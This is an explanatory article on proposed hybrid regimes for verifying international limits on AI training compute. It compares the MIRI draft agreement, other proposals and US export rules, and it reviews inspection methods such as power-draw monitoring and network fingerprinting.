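# Hybrid verification of AI compute: inspected large clusters and tracked dispersed chips

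## AI chips, clusters and what an agreement would need to check

Hybrid verification of AI compute is a proposed way to check whether countries and companies keep to an agreed limit on AI training. The limit would apply to the specialised chips that supply computing power, or compute. A hybrid regime treats these chips differently depending on how many work together. Large groups must be in declared sites, whose owners report the location and the chips inside and admit inspectors. Smaller groups can stay where they are, and the authorities track each of these dispersed chips through registers, technical checks on its location, and signed status reports that it sends. The dividing line is the group size above which chips must be in declared sites.

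No agreement of this kind is in force, though several groups have drafted one, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Such an agreement would need verification because, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, rivals who would all prefer to test more and move more slowly may still have no way to know whether the others are doing so.

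### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at the same time, and these operations make up most of a modern AI model. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000, and a single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware.

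One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them over a fast network to work on one job, in what is called a cluster. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the chips, with their power supply and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest clusters have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. An agreement has to distinguish clusters from data centres, because one data centre can hold several clusters, and one job can run across several data centres with some loss of efficiency.

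Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing data and making thousands or millions of small corrections to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips have to exchange results constantly during this process, so large training runs need fast links between chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and it needs far less traffic between chips. Shavit notes that even consumer graphics cards can run inference for some models.

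Companies use large amounts of the same hardware for both inference and research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split roughly equally between the two. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. So an observer who knows only that a building is full of AI chips running at full power knows very little about whether they are being used for a forbidden training run.

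### Operations, and operations per second

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP counts arithmetic operations, so it measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The size of a training run in FLOP is the cluster's speed multiplied by its running time, with a reduction for the time chips spend waiting.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. ("16-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers.) Take a thousand of them, and suppose that they achieve 40 percent of their rated speed, a convenient round assumption. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes

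10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips at the same efficiency would finish in seven hours.

The 10^24 FLOP threshold is at the low end of the range in existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them, and the four that set a ceiling on total training compute put it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Limiting the total makes sense because it is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model will be. But an inspector at a data center can only count chips, which gives a rate in FLOP/s. The total also depends on how long the chips run, so someone could exceed the limit with a small cluster by running it for long enough.

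Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, here 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that supplies many of the figures in this field, compares 8-bit operations instead and rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The choice of precision rarely matters much, because halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of most chips, including the H100. A more serious problem is that the unit is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Also, as chips get faster, any threshold fixed in H100-equivalents can be reached with fewer machines in a smaller room.

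### Why the proposals regulate chips

A trained model is a file that people can copy without anyone noticing, and much the same is true of the code that produced it. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured. Each one costs about as much as a car, and a frontier project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

AI chips also come from very few places. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of them. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest features. A verifier with people at a handful of plants could therefore record almost every new AI chip when it is made. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, because there are so few plants, governments could in the worst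 case stop production altogether. The main exception is Huawei. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, and its chips, about 6 percent of those sold in 2025, are made in a separate manufacturing chain. An agreement would need China's cooperation to count those.

Counting what already exists is a bigger job. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, with Nvidia responsible for about half of the units and about two thirds of the computing power. The total in H100-equivalents happens to be close to the same number. (Epoch AI equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with about 3 percent of the world stock, which implies some 22 million.)

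The stock of AI computing capacity is growing fast, though its growth has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) puts the latest yearly growth at a factor of 2.6. Extrapolating at that pace gives a world total of more than 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. A register would have to keep up with shipments such as those of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs and shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

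The distribution of this stock matters more for a hybrid regime than its size. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database compiled from satellite images and permits, covers an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in 86 sites, which inspectors could plausibly visit. The remaining 56 percent is partly in large sites that the database does not yet include and partly in smaller holdings, which are the reason for a second set of rules.

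### Completeness and correctness

If a government declares its chips, a suspicious rival has to check separately whether the declaration is complete and whether it is correct. A complete declaration includes all the relevant chips, with none left out in a warehouse somewhere. For it to be correct, the declared chips must be doing what their owner says.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work in a similar way, but they split completeness into two tasks. The first is to make sure new chips don't slip away between the factory and the register, and the second is to find existing chips that were never registered. If the first task succeeds, the second is a one-time search when the agreement begins. They expect this search to be the weakest part of any regime, and the record of US export controls, which already try to keep advanced chips from reaching China, shows why. Epoch AI estimates, with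 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is comparable to all the compute the AI company xAI had at the time. Analysts cannot say within a factor of five how much compute was smuggled, and a verifier would start with the same uncertainty.

Correctness is hard to verify for a different reason, which Shavit illustrates with uranium. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has to establish how states use equipment they are entitled to own. AI chips pose the same problem, since permitted and forbidden training runs may differ only in code and data.

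One approach is to account for how the chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a record of its chips' activities, lets a verifier confirm the record, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The unexplained share has to be small, because a site with 10,000 H100s that accounts for 95 percent of its chip time still has unexplained time equivalent to 500 chips running around the clock. On the assumptions used above, those 500 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months.

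Shavit's paper was an early attempt to design a whole system around both checks, and much of the later work builds on it. It assumes a "covert adversary", an owner who would gladly break the rules but only if it can go on looking compliant. The system has three parts:

- *On the chip*, firmware occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. These snapshots are a fingerprint of whatever the chip was training.
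- *At the data centre*, the owner keeps a transcript of each training run: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For every snapshot, the owner must produce a transcript that accounts for it, and owner and inspector jointly check that retraining from the transcript would really have led to those weights. They do this in a secure setting, so that the inspector does not walk off with trade secrets.
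- *In the supply chain*, governments keep track of every chip, so that no owner can build up a secret stock and declare only the rest.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. If an illicit run used 1 percent of an owner's chips and left a usable snapshot on each, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of including none of them. If the run used only 0.1 percent of the chips, inspectors would need to sample around 3,000 for the same confidence. Chips missing from the register would never be sampled, so even perfect inspections would not detect a run that used only those chips.

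Shavit acknowledges several gaps in the design. When he wrote, hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features it requires, and governments might be unable to modify or even find them. Because of these chips and consumer hardware, the system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. It also doesn't address small-scale training, and it assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to require large runs, which AI researchers dispute.

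### Visiting the site or tracking the chip

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to establish where chips are, and the hybrid idea uses both. In the low-tech one, international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none of them leave. This could begin right away, with chips of any age, and inspectors who are already on site can go on to examine how the owner is using the chips. The main difficulty is that states and companies would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings, and every additional site means more visits and another negotiation over what the inspectors may see.

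The high-tech alternative is to leave the chips where they are and verify their location remotely. A chip exchanges messages with servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Nobody has to enter a building, and the owner may reveal only the general area. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection against tampering before a verifier can rely on the method. It also requires new chips, or an extra processor next to each old one. Even a chip that is where its owner said could be taking part in a forbidden run.

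A hybrid regime sends inspectors to large clusters of chips and relies on remote checks for small ones. This seems sensible as long as small clusters are harmless, but low-communication training may make them a concern because it lets separate groups of chips train one model together while exchanging updates only occasionally. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. They suggest that monitoring may have to reach even relatively small data centres, since a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to keep its sites just below the threshold for inspection. It is unclear whether any threshold is low enough that the chips below it could not be combined for a forbidden training run, yet high enough that inspectors could find and visit every site above it.

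## What a hybrid regime is and which proposals come close

In a hybrid regime, the size of a cluster determines how the authorities check its chips. Suppose the dividing line is 1,000 H100-equivalents. A company with 5,000 H100s in one building has to declare the site, list the chips and admit inspectors. A university with 40 H100s can keep them in its own computer room, but it has to register each one and let the authorities check remotely that the chips are still there. If the university later connects another 2,000 chips to those 40, the cluster is above the line and the university must declare the site.

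A hybrid regime needs four rules: a definition of a cluster, so that everyone agrees on which chips to count together; a numerical size threshold; a duty to declare sites and admit inspectors above that threshold; and a duty to have chips tracked below it. The tracking duty is the easiest to leave out, because regulations often exempt small quantities. But a regime without it would not be a hybrid, because it would only inspect large clusters. Nobody would know how many chips the exempt owners held, or notice if someone gathered those chips together.

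### Layering, sequence and menu

Three other arrangements also combine inspections with remote checks, and it is easy to mistake them for a hybrid.

Layering means using both kinds of check on the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a layered regime that they expect to be enough to prevent violations at known sites. Every chip is in a monitored facility where inspectors have physical access, cameras watch the hardware, and instruments measure power and network traffic. The chips also have their own security features. If a chip sends a false location, an inspector can still see that it is gone. In a hybrid regime, the university's 40 chips would have no such backup, but a hybrid can still use layering above the dividing line. For example, the company's 5,000 chips could report their location between inspections.

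A sequence uses one method now and the other later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) justify consolidation this way in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that consolidation might be unnecessary if there were other ways to monitor chips, but that with today's chips the only alternative they can see is to destroy the existing stock. They expect it to take two to five years to develop security features that could withstand a capable state that fears being caught. Manufacturers would then have to produce chips with these features, or someone would have to retrofit the old ones, which they think could take one to two years if the authorities already know where the chips are.

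A hybrid regime chooses the verification method by cluster size, whereas a sequenced regime chooses it by date. An agreement could do both, for example by setting a very low size threshold for inspections at first and raising it as remote checks improve, so that inspectors eventually visit only the largest clusters.

Under a menu, either inspection or tracking satisfies the rule. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that the US Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of its annual defence bill, is a menu. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the House committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose between periodic on-site audits and location signals, either of which is enough. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) also lists company attestations as an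 option. Because a menu has no dividing line between large clusters and dispersed chips, the department could accept location signals alone from a site with 50,000 chips.

### Article V of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed rules on consolidation. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate verification. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Article V, "Chip Consolidation", determines which chips must go into declared sites.

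The dividing line is very low, at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, and smaller clusters would be even harder to find. Anything larger is a "covered chip cluster". Chips count as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if they are networked to work on the same jobs. The definition also sets a memory limit, so a set of slow chips with as much memory as 17 H100s would be covered too.

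Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and fall outside the definition, but three in one building are a covered cluster. A single GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, is also covered. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the definition would affect hardly any private individuals but many university departments and start-ups.

Countries would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find all their covered clusters and bring them into declared sites. By the same deadline they would have to submit a register with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Several further duties keep it accurate:

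- A country must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. Inspectors can watch the move.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot write off a thousand chips and quietly repair them.
- Countries may not spread their chips over so many sites that monitoring becomes infeasible. If they do, the technical body can require them to consolidate further.

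Consolidation leaves the chips with their owners. Large data centres stay where they are and accept monitoring by cameras and regular visits from inspectors. An appendix to the draft says that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become declared sites if their owners can secure them. Clusters below 1,000 have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, where their owners can continue to use them remotely. The appendix has no general rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000.

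To make this more acceptable, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer owners cheap electricity at the new site. The US government could also take property for public use under the Fifth Amendment, provided it pays compensation. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic for clusters that have to move. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but acknowledge that consolidation could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space and power.

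The rules are much looser below 16 H100-equivalents. Owners may keep their chips outside declared sites if they don't combine them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. A country also may not break up a covered cluster to escape the rules, for instance by splitting 20 chips in one room into two groups of ten. To enforce these rules, countries need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips. Article V does not require a register of small holdings, location checks or attestation.

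Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip and every sale but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to be unaccounted for once countries have catalogued the covered clusters, and they expect whistleblowers and other sources to reveal new clusters.

The number of dispersed chips would depend on whether small owners could still buy new ones. Article VI of the draft requires the authorities to track all new AI chips from the factory until their installation in declared clusters. Read literally, this means that no new chip could go to a small owner, so the dispersed stock would consist only of chips sold before the agreement and would shrink as they failed. But the notes to Article V also mention monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent, which suggests that a legal market in small quantities would continue, and the dispersed stock could then grow. If small holdings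 made up only 0.2 percent of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, they would total 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 6,250 holdings at the maximum size, and no authority would have a list of them.

Article V is therefore half of a hybrid. It defines a cluster, sets a size threshold and requires inspections above it, but does not require tracking below it. The head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower threshold.

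### The staged versions

The notes to Article V also describe an optional staged version, in which countries consolidate the largest clusters first. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be in the system within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. Staging gives intelligence services time to improve their methods before they have to search for small clusters, but it also gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Scher and colleagues compare the staged version to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

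The appendix has a different schedule, with a faster start and a much later finish:

| Time after the agreement starts | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | All covered clusters, meaning above 16 |

The final step is well past the 120-day deadline in Article V, and the draft does not reconcile the two. Most chips would still be monitored early, because a few very large clusters hold most of them. Scher and colleagues estimate this by fitting a Pareto distribution to the cluster sizes in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. This distribution is a standard curve for quantities in which a few very large items make up most of the total. The schedule assumes that governments have prepared well in advance and already know where the clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents are.

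During this period the arrangement would look quite like a hybrid, with inspectors at the large sites and software reporting the location of at least some chips elsewhere. A cluster of 500 chips might not be monitored until day 100, but from day 1 any chip that receives a performance or security update would also be required to have location tracking in its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

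There are two important differences. First, an owner can avoid the tracking by refusing the update, and Scher and colleagues don't think the security of current chips would stop a state. Second, they use the tracking mainly to find clusters that have to be consolidated. In the appendix, they rate eleven ways of finding chips, from mandatory reporting to sting operations, for clusters of different sizes. They rate firmware tracking as somewhat useful for clusters of 16 or 100 H100-equivalents. For a single chip, they mark none of the eleven as useful and give the date of registration as "never".

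### Other proposals for an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find that only the MIRI draft includes consolidating chips into monitored facilities. This may understate how common the idea is. Scher and Thiergart, whose report is also among the eight, suggest that governments centralise chips as soon as possible, for instance by offering tax incentives to universities and start-ups that put their chips in large data centres. They concede that this may not be politically feasible. Inspectors can also visit large data centres without any chips being moved, and seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors.

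Seven proposals also include a register of chip locations, and six have both inspectors and a register. The two main components of a hybrid are therefore common, but these proposals lack a rule that assigns inspectors and the register by cluster size.

Three of the others propose complete agreements with their own limits, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare them. They are *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025). The first two state their cluster limits in FLOP/s, so the sizes given for them below are approximate conversions, made by dividing by the speed of an H100.

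| Proposal | Cluster size that requires a licence or monitoring | Cluster size that is illegal | Training run that is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 16 H100-equivalents | No limit | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 | About 10,000 | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 | About 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit | No limit | 10^25 FLOP |

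The proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues both have size tiers, which determine whether an owner needs a licence and whether it may operate the cluster at all. The tiers do not separate clusters to be inspected from chips to be tracked. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would be declared and inspected under the MIRI draft, licensed under Aguirre's proposal, and illegal under Miotti and colleagues' proposal.

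Miotti and colleagues' proposal comes closer to a hybrid because it combines on-site inspectors with a register of chip locations. If the register included chips in clusters below 100 H100-equivalents, and the authorities could check its entries, the proposal would have most of what a hybrid needs. Koopmanschap and Barten record which measures each proposal contains, but not which chips each measure applies to, so their comparison doesn't show whether the register covers these smaller clusters.

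Aguirre's proposal has a register but no on-site inspectors. It relies on cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, restrictions on how fast chips can communicate, and switches that can disable chips. This makes it closer to a pure tracking regime for clusters of every size. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose inspectors, cameras, and firmware licences that let a chip run only with current permission. Because they set no limit on cluster size, their proposal resembles layering.

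The remaining four, including Scher and Thiergart's report, are mainly studies of verification methods and do not specify the thresholds. Someone could combine the methods they describe into a hybrid regime, but judging by Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence, none of the eight proposals sets out a complete one.

### Size tiers in US export rules

US export controls are a useful comparison because officials have had to write size limits into law and define what counts towards them, although the controls do not limit training in general.

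These rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, would have created a worldwide licensing system with an exception for small quantities. Under this exception, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The exception did not apply to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, companies that wanted to build data centres abroad could apply to become "validated end-users" and receive one authorisation for many shipments.

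This treated large data centres and small buyers differently, as a hybrid regime would, but the exception limited how many chips a buyer received in a year. A buyer that used the full allowance for three years could have connected more than 5,000 H100s. A threshold based on cluster size would apply to the total number of chips connected.

The rule never took effect in practice. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

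Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) examines a three-tier Commerce Department draft that the press obtained in March 2026. The simplest procedure would have applied to purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Larger purchases would have needed approval in advance. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in the American AI industry.

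The Fudan authors expected US officials to demand access to middle-tier data centres to inspect servers and operating logs. They also thought the small-purchase exception might require location checks like those in the Chip Security Act. With both features, the draft would have been close to a full hybrid, at least for exported chips. But they predicted both features from leaked information, and the government withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it.

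The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets the size limit now in force. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until January 2027. It deals with companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that its export rules did not cover such remote computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

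Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. Data centres that already provided this much to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

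Operators might try to avoid a limit of this kind by dividing their computing among several sites, and the rule covers this case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The MIRI draft addresses the same problem with its bandwidth limit and its clause on chips networked to work together. An inspector could check a connection against the limit of 25 gigabits per second, whereas the meaning of a unified whole could be disputed. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, already advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count them together.

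The November rule differs from a hybrid both above and below its limit of 12 million TPP. It requires a licence above the limit, but the licence controls who may use the chips and does not by itself require inspections. The new control does not apply below the limit, so a data centre could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence under this provision, and without registering the chips or reporting where they are.

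## How large declared sites are inspected

The owner of a data centre with 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers might declare the site and state that the chips only run existing models for customers. Article VII of the MIRI draft would require the owner to accept continuous verification. Scher and colleagues list methods inspectors could use, including cameras, meters for power and network traffic, declarations of the chips' work, and reruns of part of that work. Some are routine in other industries, while others exist only as designs or laboratory experiments.

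### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors first compare the serial numbers on the chips with the register. A random sample works poorly because someone who diverts chips is likely to take whole servers. If two of the 2,500 servers are missing, inspectors who open half of them still have a 25 percent chance of overlooking the loss. They need to do one full count at the start and then confirm that no chips have left the site.

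Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor the racks. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a rack, and the camera footage shows who it was and what they carried away. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing another of the agency's practices, checking a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Seals won't stay intact for long in a data centre, because technicians have to open servers to replace failed parts. An inspector or a camera has to watch each repair.

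A full count and unbroken seals prove that the declared chips are present, but not how the owner uses them.

### Declaring the work

The owner therefore has to declare what the chips are doing. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the declaration would contain model weights, code, training and usage data, and intermediate results. The owner would submit all of these through technology that keeps them confidential.

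A dishonest owner could describe work falsely, describe forbidden work truthfully and hope nobody notices, or leave some work out of the declaration. Inspectors can catch a false description by rerunning the work, and they can look for forbidden work by testing the declared models and code against the rules. To find omissions, they have to account for nearly all the site's chip time. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will try to get past whichever check is weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it.

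At the example site, the obvious way to cheat is to secretly train a model alongside the declared inference. Inspectors would look for this mainly in power use and network traffic.

### Detecting training from a site's power

A power meter is attractive because inspectors can own it and its readings don't depend on the site owner's chips or software. But total consumption is only a rough guide to whether a site is training AI. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), and other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can use power in a similar way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

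In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) supplied such figures for a method that looks for a steady rhythm in a site's power draw. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, drawing about 30 percent less power during the exchange. The site's power therefore rises and falls roughly once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm in the paper's model, because the software regroups customers' requests at every step.

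The training rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested, and a test for one fixed frequency then loses it. Kimpson and colleagues follow the drift with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, measure the strength of each frequency in each frame, and search for the best path through the frames:

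score = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames, k_j is the narrow frequency band that the path occupies in frame j, and L is the logarithm of the power in that band relative to the frame's median. The second sum penalizes changes in frequency. Training scores high because its strongest frequency moves slowly, whereas a path through the random fluctuations of inference has to keep jumping between frequencies, which lowers its score.

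In simulations of a whole data centre, the new method detected training in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings from a compliant site. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the new method's detection rate falls to about a third.

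A 1 percent false-alarm rate would still mean about three alarms a day at an honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues combine successive recordings into one test with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to randomly vary the amount of work between exchanges, which in its strongest form hid the rhythm in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way, but nearly all the others would have escaped it however long the inspectors watched. The owner also needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model while hiding the rhythm. The researchers measured this increase on a very small model, and it may be different for a large one.

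All the power readings came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had to devise its inference part themselves. At a real site, some legitimate work is also rhythmic and could trigger the alarm. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm altogether, and owners may install one anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors would then need a second meter between the battery and the chips.

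The method is also less useful against small runs. In the simulation, the honest site runs four small training jobs that together make up 5 percent of its AI load, and Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that these jobs seldom trigger it. At the example site, each job would use around 250 H100s, which at 40 percent efficiency would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. A detector with this threshold could therefore miss a run that the MIRI draft bans. Metering each row of servers separately might help, because a small run would make up a larger share of a row's load.

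### Checking individual chips and the total

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a much closer measurement on a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. He clamped a probe to the chip's supply cable and recorded the current while it did its declared work of reading prompts, generating text and idling. He then fitted a statistical model to these recordings and used it to flag readings that differed from them, so inspectors using this method don't have to guess what hidden training will look like.

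The monitor caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training, the shortest of which lasted five seconds. The median detection delay was three seconds, and the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, inspectors monitoring 20,000 chips separately would face about 55,000 false alarms a day.

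The method also depends on reference recordings that include idling and exclude undeclared work. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm stayed on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which made the failure obvious. Once training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in a test where training and inference shared the chip, but its behaviour on declared work gave no sign of the fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during recording.

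Neither method measures how much computing took place, which is what a limit in FLOP requires. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could escape even a perfect energy meter. The energy that a chip uses per operation varies with the numbers it multiplies, their format and its voltage, and the owner controls all of these. The owner can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of the site's capacity, the energy left over is enough for hidden work of up to

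h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + overhead slack

In this formula, h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The slack comes from uncertainty about idle power, cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

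On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the worst-case result was 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This figure is a cautious upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hides at least 0.41. Under the strictest conditions, in which inspectors can rerun the declared work at the chip settings they observed, the upper bound falls to 0.059.

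If 0.059 also held for the 20,000 H100s, the owner could hide as much computation as 1,180 chips perform at their full rated speed. At that rate, the hidden work would reach 10^24 FLOP in ten days but would take 27 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling in two of the other proposals. Energy accounting could therefore help to enforce a high limit, but it is much too imprecise to enforce MIRI's limit.

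### Limiting and recording network traffic

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so inspectors could require the links between groups of chips to be slow. The site could still serve customers, but a large training run would become impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider this method especially promising. It is simple to check, but it becomes less effective as low-communication training improves, and it doesn't prevent training inside a single group.

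A design from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative would instead record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. The inspectors can later pick some hashes and require the owner to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work accounts for it.

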